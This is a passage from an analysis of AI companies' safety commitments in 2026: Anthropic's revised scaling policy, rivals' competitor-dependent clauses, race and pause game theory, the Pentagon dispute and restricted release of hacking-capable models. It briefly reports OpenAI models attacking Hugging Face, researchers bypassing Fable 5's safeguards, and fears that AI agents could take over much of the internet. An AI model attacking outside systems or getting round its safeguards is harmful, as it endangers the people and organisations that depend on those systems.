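- They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.
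- They made companies' risk assessments of internal models confidential.

The three business groups still wanted more, including at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty.

This is good evidence that lobbying weakened the law, but not that voluntary promises did. In the passages the committee quotes, the business groups complain about the bill's scope, trade secrets and penalties. They don't argue that voluntary frameworks had made a law unnecessary.

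After lobbying, the final version of California's SB 53 kept the duties that leading developers could meet with documents they already published. It dropped independent audits, which would have been new for most of them, since few had described even internal audits in their frameworks. Anthropic's letter likewise praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates". Voluntary practice probably made it easier to pass a law, but also easier to settle for one that required little more of the leading developers than they were already doing. New York then reduced the requirements in its own bill to nearly the same level.

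There is less evidence that the promises delayed legislation. The White House commitments didn't stop California's legislature from passing the stricter SB 1047 only a year later. Congress has still not passed a comparable federal law, but there are other explanations. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The stated aim was to avoid 50 conflicting sets of rules, an argument against state laws that doesn't depend on companies' safety promises.

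OpenAI's position has changed the most. In 2024 it opposed California's attempt to regulate frontier models, but in August 2026 it called for a stronger SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to breach other organisations' security. OpenAI made this request more than two and a half years after publishing its own framework, but only weeks after its models had hacked Hugging Face.

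## Costly promises: pausing development and refusing military uses

The practices that have spread so far, such as publishing a framework or filtering questions about pathogens, cost a frontier developer little compared with what it earns. Anthropic made two promises that could cost far more. It said it would stop training or releasing models it couldn't make safe, and it refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the first promise with a much weaker one. Three days later, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products after it refused to drop its limits on military use.

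### The original promise and its exceptions

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to protect them. If a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon and the filters to block that use weren't ready, Anthropic would have had to hold the model back, regardless of lost revenue or its rivals' progress.

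The promise always had exceptions, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, describes how they grew. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. The second version, from October 2024, was much broader. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it would acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

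This was a rival-dependent clause, a provision in a safety framework that ties a company's obligations to what its competitors do. Still, Anthropic would pause by default, though a competitor's carelessness could excuse it from pausing.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reverses that starting point. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, publish its Risk Reports, and maintain a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", whose goals it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments.

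Anthropic now presents the more demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following them unilaterally. One of them, which it previously presented as its own obligation, is security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing the weights of a model that could automate AI research.

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do collectively. If one paused while others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

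A lone pause might not make the world less safe. In Gan's model of three racing labs, one lab's slowdown made a catastrophe less likely because the others slowed down somewhat too. The result might not hold if the lab that slowed were much more careful than the rest, which is the case Anthropic has in mind. Williams and Freund add that a pause would credibly signal that the company considered the risks serious, and that it might push governments to act. A Risk Report in which the company called the danger unacceptable but defended releasing the model would get much less attention.

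Anthropic also had practical reasons for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive to conclude that the model hadn't crossed it. Anthropic may also have been unable to put some of the safeguards in place. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

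### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic still promises to delay its models in some circumstances. An appendix to version 3.0 sets out three scenarios that depend on its competitors.

| Scenario | What must be true | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
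| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction in risk | Yes, until it catches up |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better, and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

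The two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, and the threshold for that label is very high. In February, Anthropic defined these as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, a model qualifies either if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. If progress normally multiplied a measure of training scale and efficiency by 9 in a year, doubling the speed would multiply it by 81.

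Under the July version, Anthropic would also not consider the threshold crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. That is reasonable if the aim is to detect runaway acceleration, but it means the company could rely heavily on AI to do its research without triggering either promise to delay.

The appendix does not require Anthropic to delay when several developers are close together and at least one is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says worries it. Anthropic is then not clearly ahead, and one careless competitor is enough to release it from any duty to delay, because its competitors do not all have strong safety measures. If Anthropic had five relevant competitors and each had an independent 80 percent chance of being careful enough, there would be only a 33 percent chance that all five were.

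Anthropic also judges whether the evidence about its competitors is strong enough, and admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. If it decides to go ahead with a dangerous model partly because rivals' models are just as dangerous, it must explain the comparison in a Risk Report. Its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the directors, must then approve the report. This makes the decision harder to hide, but both bodies are still part of the company's own governance.

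In April, Anthropic added that it may also pause in other circumstances, and it now says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no scenario applies. The company describes the April changes as mostly clarifications. It was already free to pause, and outsiders couldn't show that it had failed to consider doing so.

### The clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

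Other developers had already made their promises depend on what their rivals did. In the trial version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI said it would release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, and would continue developing only those at "high" or lower. Its revised framework of April 15, 2025 allows it to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, conclude that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the rival.

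OpenAI's last condition makes its clause stricter than Anthropic's old one. A company that always stays slightly safer than its least careful competitor can still lower its standards a long way, but not to that competitor's level.

Google DeepMind's clause is broader. In May 2024, the company wrote that if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would pause deployment or development, or take additional measures to keep models without those safeguards from reaching the threshold. In the February 4, 2025 version of its framework, it described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole and added that its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it listed no conditions that it would have to meet before reducing its safeguards.

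In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that posed a "critical" risk and not to release one that posed a "high" risk. The framework had no separate clause about competitors, but its "uniquely enable" test had a similar effect, because Meta's model might no longer count as a critical risk if a rival had an equally dangerous one.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded in 2026 that all four companies had weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. Still, the wording of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks supports the finding for those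 two companies.

But version 3.0 can't have caused those changes, because both came about a year earlier. Anthropic's broader exception of October 2024 is a more plausible cause. It preceded Google DeepMind's clause by four months and OpenAI's by six, so the exception may have spread from company to company as frameworks did. The companies may also have reached the same conclusion independently, since all faced the same competition.

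### Did the promise ever constrain Anthropic?

Critics argue that if a company drops a promise when it is about to become hard to keep, the promise never really constrained it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that many outsiders saw the old policy as a compromise in which Anthropic could keep building more powerful models because it had agreed to stop if its safeguards fell behind.

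Anthropic's employees encouraged this reading. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, says they told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When someone complained that it wasn't clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, answered that the conditions were very clear and that the critic evidently hadn't read them. Habryka argues that the policy made it socially acceptable for Anthropic's staff to take part in the AI race. If he is right, the company benefited from a promise it later withdrew.

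Hubinger has since said that he was describing where the lines were, not claiming that they would never move. The policy had always allowed revisions. Sam Bowman, also at Anthropic, says that the company misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by 2026. He argues that the new commitments still matter because they let outsiders verify more. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, defends the change by arguing that nobody knew enough in 2023 to choose binding commitments wisely.

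Commentators agree more about the decision to drop the promise than about the promise itself. Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, use its old exception and argue that its models added little risk, or openly drop the promise. They prefer the last, partly because they never thought a pause was likely. Even Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and says that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company to answer for making the promise.

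The evidence suggests that the old promise influenced Anthropic when complying was manageable, as with its filters against biological weapons. But Anthropic's list of what the policy achieved includes no halted training run or delayed release. The company rewrote the policy before its higher levels took effect, so nobody can know how the company would have acted under them. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether the commitments would ever force a pause, and the estimated chance fell to nearly zero.

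Withdrawing the promise still had a drawback, because a deadline that might stop a launch makes staff finish safety work on time. The Roadmap is meant to create similar pressure by embarrassing the company if it misses its goals. The threat of embarrassment is probably enough for ordinary engineering projects, but it is weaker when a safeguard puts a major product at risk.

### When "I will if you will" can work

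In its new policy, Anthropic assumes that a company may be willing to pause if others do, but not alone. Whether a conditional promise can produce a pause depends on what the companies want most. The table shows one company's payoffs in two simple games against a rival with the same choices. Higher numbers are better.

| What the company does | What its rival does | Payoff if winning matters most | Payoff if avoiding a disaster matters most |
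|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 3 | 4 |
| Races | Pauses | 4 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 |
| Pauses | Races | 1 | 1 |

If winning matters most, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives each company one point more than pausing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2 points each, although each would get 3 if both paused. A simple "I will if you will" agreement fails because each company would want to break it once the other had paused.

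If avoiding a disaster matters most, a company whose rival pauses does best by pausing too. Economists call this an assurance game. Suppose the outcome is worth 4 to a company if both pause, 3 if only its rival pauses, 2 if both race, and 1 if it pauses alone. If the rival keeps its promise to pause with probability q, pausing is worth 4q + (1 − q) on average and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so pausing is better when q is above one half. Companies that sincerely promise to pause may therefore still race because they don't trust one another.

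*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what determines how much a company values winning the race to build AI. Teams differ in capability, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down by the same amount, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. The enmity between teams is e. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster.

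When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and e is 0.4, so its safety level is 0.5. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, which would be worth slightly less than 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − 0.4) × 0.5, or 0.3, so the second team has no reason to do so. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent.

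This supports Anthropic's promise to take more care when it has a clear lead. It also suggests that hostility can be as dangerous as a close race. A company has little reason to take risks to win if it believes its rival would use advanced AI nearly as well, but strong reason if it thinks the rival's victory would be a catastrophe.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that more information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows exactly how far ahead its rivals are can work out how much safety it must give up to catch up. This is a problem for clauses that depend on what rivals do, because Anthropic needs information about its competitors' models to know whether it is in the lead, and exchanging that information could intensify the race. Information about whether rivals are keeping their safety promises is less likely to intensify it.

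Han and colleagues (2022), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, study how such promises could spread, using an evolutionary model in which developers tend to copy strategies that earn more. Safety precautions slow a developer down, while skipping them risks a disaster. Punishing everyone who takes risks can backfire in this model, because in some races the benefits of speed outweigh the danger. Across the short races they examined, the researchers got better results by letting developers choose whether to promise to act safely and then punishing only those who broke the promise.

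AI companies' promises mostly lack a penalty for breaking them. In the first game, where winning matters most, breaking a joint pause earns one extra point. To deter that, the chance of being caught times the penalty would have to exceed one point, so with a 50 percent chance the penalty would have to exceed two points. California's fines don't supply this penalty, because a developer can rewrite a promise before breaking it, much as Anthropic did in February.

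### What other companies would need to verify

Verification can partly substitute for punishment if it works quickly. Suppose a company secretly races while its rival pauses, and the rival resumes as soon as it finds out. In the first game, the cheater earns 4 until then and 2 afterwards. If the cheating goes undetected for less than half of the agreed period, the cheater averages less than the 3 it would have earned by pausing.

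A joint pause would therefore need inspectors who could detect a breach in time to respond. They would have to see training runs, internal use and the safeguards themselves, because a company could keep training and using stronger models without releasing them. The companies would also need to agree in advance on what would start and end a pause. Otherwise a rival could follow the agreement's wording while abandoning its substance, or claim that the conditions for resuming had already been met.

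Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed having outside evaluators work permanently inside every frontier developer, with access like that of employees, to check whether the company's training and safeguards match its claims. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that this access would include the company's offices, systems and internal risk assessments. The evaluators could publish their findings independently, with limited restrictions on confidential and security-sensitive material.

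This would be much better evidence than a company's own report, and it would let developers verify one another's safety practices without revealing secrets to competitors. But evaluators can inspect only the companies that let them in. They also need enough independence to report a breach even when the company objects, and someone has to act on what they report.

### The 2026 calls for a joint slowdown

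In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause AI development if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, as quoted in Lawfare. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that AI systems were already speeding up the company's own research and might eventually design and develop their successors without human help. According to The Jakarta Post's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), the company said that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead.

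Within days, OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing down or pausing, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. In the table's terms, all three were saying they preferred a joint pause to a race. If they meant it, the main obstacles to a pause were a lack of trust and the difficulty of verification.

These calls were open to doubt, since they all depended on several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that no company committed to going first, and that the proposals didn't define what would trigger a pause, what would lift it, or who would decide. A company risks little by calling for a pause on such terms, because it can expect never to have to pause. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing the week before, which led some observers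 to suspect that it wanted publicity. The magazine also doubted that companies preparing to sell shares would agree to slow down.

Amodei made a more specific proposal on September 12. He had become more worried about AI speeding up its own development, and about the OpenAI models that had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over large parts of the internet. Staff may also have added to the pressure. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that two Anthropic researchers had recently left with warnings about the race.

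Amodei's plan starts with the embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on how quickly AI capabilities could advance, and democratic governments would seek a wider agreement, particularly with China. He suggests checkpoints rather than a halt to training. A model that reached a certain capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance further. He also raises the idea of a "speed limit" on AI improving itself.

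Anthropic committed to giving the evaluators access without waiting for its competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded directly to Amodei's essay and promised the same unusual form of access, while Elon Musk wrote only that "Dario is right". Altman's promise is a small but fairly clear example of a commitment spreading. But allowing inspection demands far less of a company than slowing development, and the limits on speed still depend on an agreement.

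Competition law is one obstacle to that agreement. Rivals who jointly delay their products can look like a cartel, even if their motive is safety. The Lawfare article argues that uncertainty about these rules already discourages labs from working together, and Amodei wants governments to provide limited exemptions for safety. If the obstacle is real, companies can't remove it by improving their voluntary commitments.

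Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips and preventing the theft of models. Those measures could preserve enough of a lead for American companies to slow down, much as a lead lets developers take more safety precautions in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But they might also increase enmity, and Chinese developers would have little reason to join an agreement designed to keep them behind. Amodei accepts that any agreement with an authoritarian government must address the risk of secret violations.

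### The limits that Anthropic refused to drop

Anthropic behaved very differently when the Pentagon asked it to allow any lawful use of Claude, the company's family of models. Anthropic insisted on keeping two restrictions, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. It argued that current models weren't reliable enough to make lethal decisions by themselves, and that AI surveillance threatened civil liberties.

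The Pentagon replied that a private supplier shouldn't dictate how the military operates. This objection is serious because voters can remove a government but not a company's executives. Anthropic answered that the government remained free to buy from someone else.

On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Hegseth required military contractors to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Days earlier, he had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology, as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports.

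Anthropic kept both limits, but they left most military uses open. When journalists pressed Amodei about Claude's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used the system. He maintained that such a use wouldn't have crossed the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision.

### What the refusal cost

The direct loss was a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, less than OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning in a day by August. Anthropic reported in its prospectus that government contracts brought in under 1 percent of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

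The company risked far more than that, because many of its business customers also work for the military. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports the company's warning that the designation could cost it billions, and the prospectus still mentioned possible material losses. But by early June, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI developer, at $965 billion. Its refusal may even have attracted users, since Claude rose to the top of Apple's US app chart just after the dispute became public. Claude's popularity had other causes too, so these figures can't show how much business the company lost, but they do show that a frontier developer could defy its own government and keep growing.

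Courts have so far disagreed about the designation. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and called the measures "illegal and baseless". On September 25, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case. That ruling leaves Anthropic shut out of Defense Department work and prevents contractors from using its products for that work, but doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

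The two cases concern different laws. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case requires a hostile motive, and neither court thought Anthropic had one. The appeals court held that the other law requires only a reasonable fear that a product might fail the military. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer questions from some researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would breach its terms.

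Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree because it has reversed several earlier decisions that favoured the executive branch.

### What Anthropic's rivals accepted

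Other developers quickly agreed to do the classified work. xAI accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" standard in February. The Future of Life Institute notes that xAI has also promised military AI "without ideological constraints". OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the order against Anthropic. In April, The Information reported that Google had signed a classified contract for "any lawful government purpose".

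OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two limits and added a third, against using its models for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But its contract allowed all lawful uses, and the term on autonomous weapons applied only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control, so a change in Pentagon policy could weaken that limit without OpenAI's agreement. OpenAI also relied on technical control, by running the models in its own cloud with its own safeguards and staff involved.

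After heavy criticism, OpenAI amended the contract in early March. The new wording ruled out deliberately using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance based on personal data that the government buys. This brought OpenAI much closer to Anthropic's position on that point. Google's contract reportedly stated that its models shouldn't be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gave Google no right to veto lawful operations.

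None of the three companies adopted Anthropic's limits in full, but the dispute probably affected OpenAI's contract. OpenAI changed the contract within days, on the point Anthropic had made prominent, while facing public criticism for taking the work. This is better evidence of spillover than most of the similarities between safety frameworks. The influence seems to have come through customers and the public rather than a wish to imitate Anthropic.

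Anthropic's refusal probably did little to reduce military uses of AI, because the Pentagon is a determined buyer and could move almost all the work Anthropic turned down to several other suppliers. Any reduction in domestic surveillance would come mainly from the terms those suppliers accepted, and outsiders can't see whether the Pentagon follows those terms on classified networks.

The appeals court's reasoning could also discourage other developers from setting enforceable limits. Its majority wrote that the designation depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges worried that Anthropic could build restrictions into Claude that stopped it from doing tasks the military considered necessary. Any supplier that can make its model refuse a military order could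 raise the same concern, but one that only states its principles in a contract and leaves the decision to the Pentagon probably wouldn't.

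## Holding back models that can hack: what restricted release achieved in 2026

A developer can hold back one dangerous model for a few months without its rivals' agreement. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each built models that were unusually good at hacking and gave them only to selected customers. The companies wanted the makers of important software to find and fix its flaws before attackers had equally good tools.

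OpenAI acted first, releasing GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5. Fortune (2026) reported that it was the company's first model to reach "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Ordinary customers could use the model, but automated monitors watched for suspicious activity and sometimes interfered with legitimate security work. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI therefore offered smoother access to people who verified their identity and let security teams apply for more permissive models.

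On April 7, Anthropic went much further by giving its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to just over 40 organisations and withholding it from everyone else, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. In testing, the model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It could also write exploits, which are working attacks that use such flaws. Eleven of the organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, joined a defensive effort called Project Glasswing, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model.

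A week later, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a less restricted version of an existing model, for vetted security companies and researchers. OpenAI also expanded its wider programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. On June 9, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, it released a new model in two forms. It gave selected partners Claude Mythos 5 and released Claude Fable 5, the same model with much stronger safeguards, to the public. If Fable's classifiers detect a risky request about cybersecurity, an older model answers instead.

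### The government's intervention

Three days after the release, the US government barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the ban an escalation in the American use of export controls.

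The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit in the researchers' report. The company nevertheless trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

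The order disrupted the defensive work that restricted release was supposed to support, because Anthropic's partners lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. But it also led Anthropic to begin working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The proposed criteria match those of the Frontier Model Forum's scale, which very probably grew out of this work.

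### Who influenced whom

OpenAI's April programme was probably not a copy of Anthropic's. On the day Anthropic announced its restriction, Axios reported that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model for release only to a small set of companies. OpenAI had also publicly dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing" before it limited its own cyber model, according to eWeek's *Google Reports First AI-Built Zero-Day Exploit as Cyber Model Fears Grow*.

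Influence may have run the other way, from OpenAI to Anthropic. OpenAI's February programme relaxed safeguards for people it had vetted, and by May Anthropic had begun a similar "Cyber Verification Program". However, both companies' safeguards frustrated legitimate security customers, and vetting those customers is a fairly obvious solution, so Anthropic may have reached it independently.

Neither explanation covers Anthropic's new step in April of keeping its most capable general-purpose model from the public. OpenAI instead released its next major model, GPT-5.5, to the public with strict guardrails. It limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers in late June, but did so in response to a government request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Vetting customers for special access spread, but withholding a model from the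 public, which is more expensive, spread only under government pressure.

Google followed in July with a small model specialised in finding and patching flaws, which it reserved for governments and trusted partners (Popa and Flynn, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*). Google had been a Glasswing partner since April, so it knew Anthropic's approach first-hand. But the restriction applied to a specialised tool, and Google kept selling its mainstream models.

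Meta and xAI don't appear to have announced comparable programmes. Meta may have had little to restrict. Its Muse Spark model scored zero on one test of complete simulated attacks, compared with 29 percent for Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

Three leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, kept publishing their models' weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, but when it unveiled the successor, GLM-5.3, on August 14, it held the weights back for two weeks so that vetted security partners could evaluate the model, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with strong cyber skills three days after the unveiling, so his warning can't have prompted the delay.

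Z.ai's delay is some of the most interesting evidence of spillover in this case, because the company had signed at Seoul but never published a safety framework. The American restrictions may have influenced it, but it may also have wanted to reassure customers or its own government. The delay lasted only two weeks, which is about the average time a software maintainer needs to patch one serious flaw found by Mythos Preview.

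### How far behind open-weight models are

Restricting a model keeps its abilities from attackers only until they can get the same abilities elsewhere without effective safeguards. In April, Anthropic expected other companies to catch up in six to 18 months. By early May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) had questioned that forecast because GPT-5.5 had done nearly as well as Mythos on some tests and better on others.

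Epoch AI found that those comparisons understated Anthropic's lead. Some used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models were close to the maximum score. On newer, harder tests, the version that Anthropic had given its partners was much better at building exploits. In any case, a closed rival's guardrails restrict how attackers can use it, whereas they can use an open-weight model freely and its developer can't withdraw it.

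In July, the UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, at four levels of difficulty. The easiest tasks suited technically minded beginners, and the hardest called for more than ten years of experience. It also tested whether models could carry out long attacks on simulated networks by themselves. One of these exercises has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

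For each open-weight model, the institute found the closed model that performed about equally well and counted the months between their release dates. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of February 2026, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The lag had shrunk from the 6 to 10 months the institute measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

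Three other groups have made similar estimates. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Lyptus Research rated models by how long their tasks would take a person, in a study reported by The Decoder. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the most recent estimate, from October 16.

| Who measured it | Open-weight models | Type of test | Lag behind closed models |
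|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Leading models of January to September 2025 | Internal cyber tests | 6–10 months |
| Lyptus Research | Models up to early 2026 | 291 tasks, rated by human working time | 5.7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Several benchmarks combined | About 4 months |
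| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Combined cyber index | 6–7 months |

The estimates differ partly because the tests measure different skills. Open-weight models do relatively well on short tasks and worse on long ones, where a model may stall because of poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. The British institute treats its network results as weaker evidence for this reason, and because it used only a few networks. Epoch AI said in June that its index draws on about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure exploit-building. GLM-5.2 was weak at this, scoring 21 percent on one such benchmark in CAISI's tests, compared with 57 percent for Mythos Preview.

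Epoch AI also tested a newer model, so its longer estimate doesn't prove that the gap widened between July and October. Its estimated lag for hacking is longer than the four-month average it found for general AI ability in the first part of 2026.

### Turning a lag into time for defenders

All these figures describe the past. GLM-5.2 took four months to match February's models, but an open-weight model won't necessarily match Mythos Preview four months after April. The British institute warns that its result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will make the same large jump as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

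Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the existing trend in cyber ability, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind that trend, they will reach Mythos Preview's level roughly 11 to 14 months after its announcement, between March and June 2027. A jump in ability by an open-weight developer would make this happen sooner.

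The October estimate fits this so far. In October, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index was GLM-5.3, released in August. Counting back 6 to 7 months from that release puts its ability roughly level with the closed frontier in January or February, before Mythos Preview. Defenders had therefore had at least six months in which no open-weight model could hack as well as the one Anthropic had restricted.

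But attackers can do a lot of damage with weaker models. In a report from October 29, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Software makers therefore need to deliver fixes quickly as well as write them.

The restriction also covered only customers. Vetting them could not have stopped OpenAI's own models from attacking Hugging Face in July.

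### What defenders did with the time

By May 22, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for other companies, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Anthropic didn't report how many of the flaws the partners found had been fixed in total.

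It gave much more detail about open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated as serious | 6,202 |
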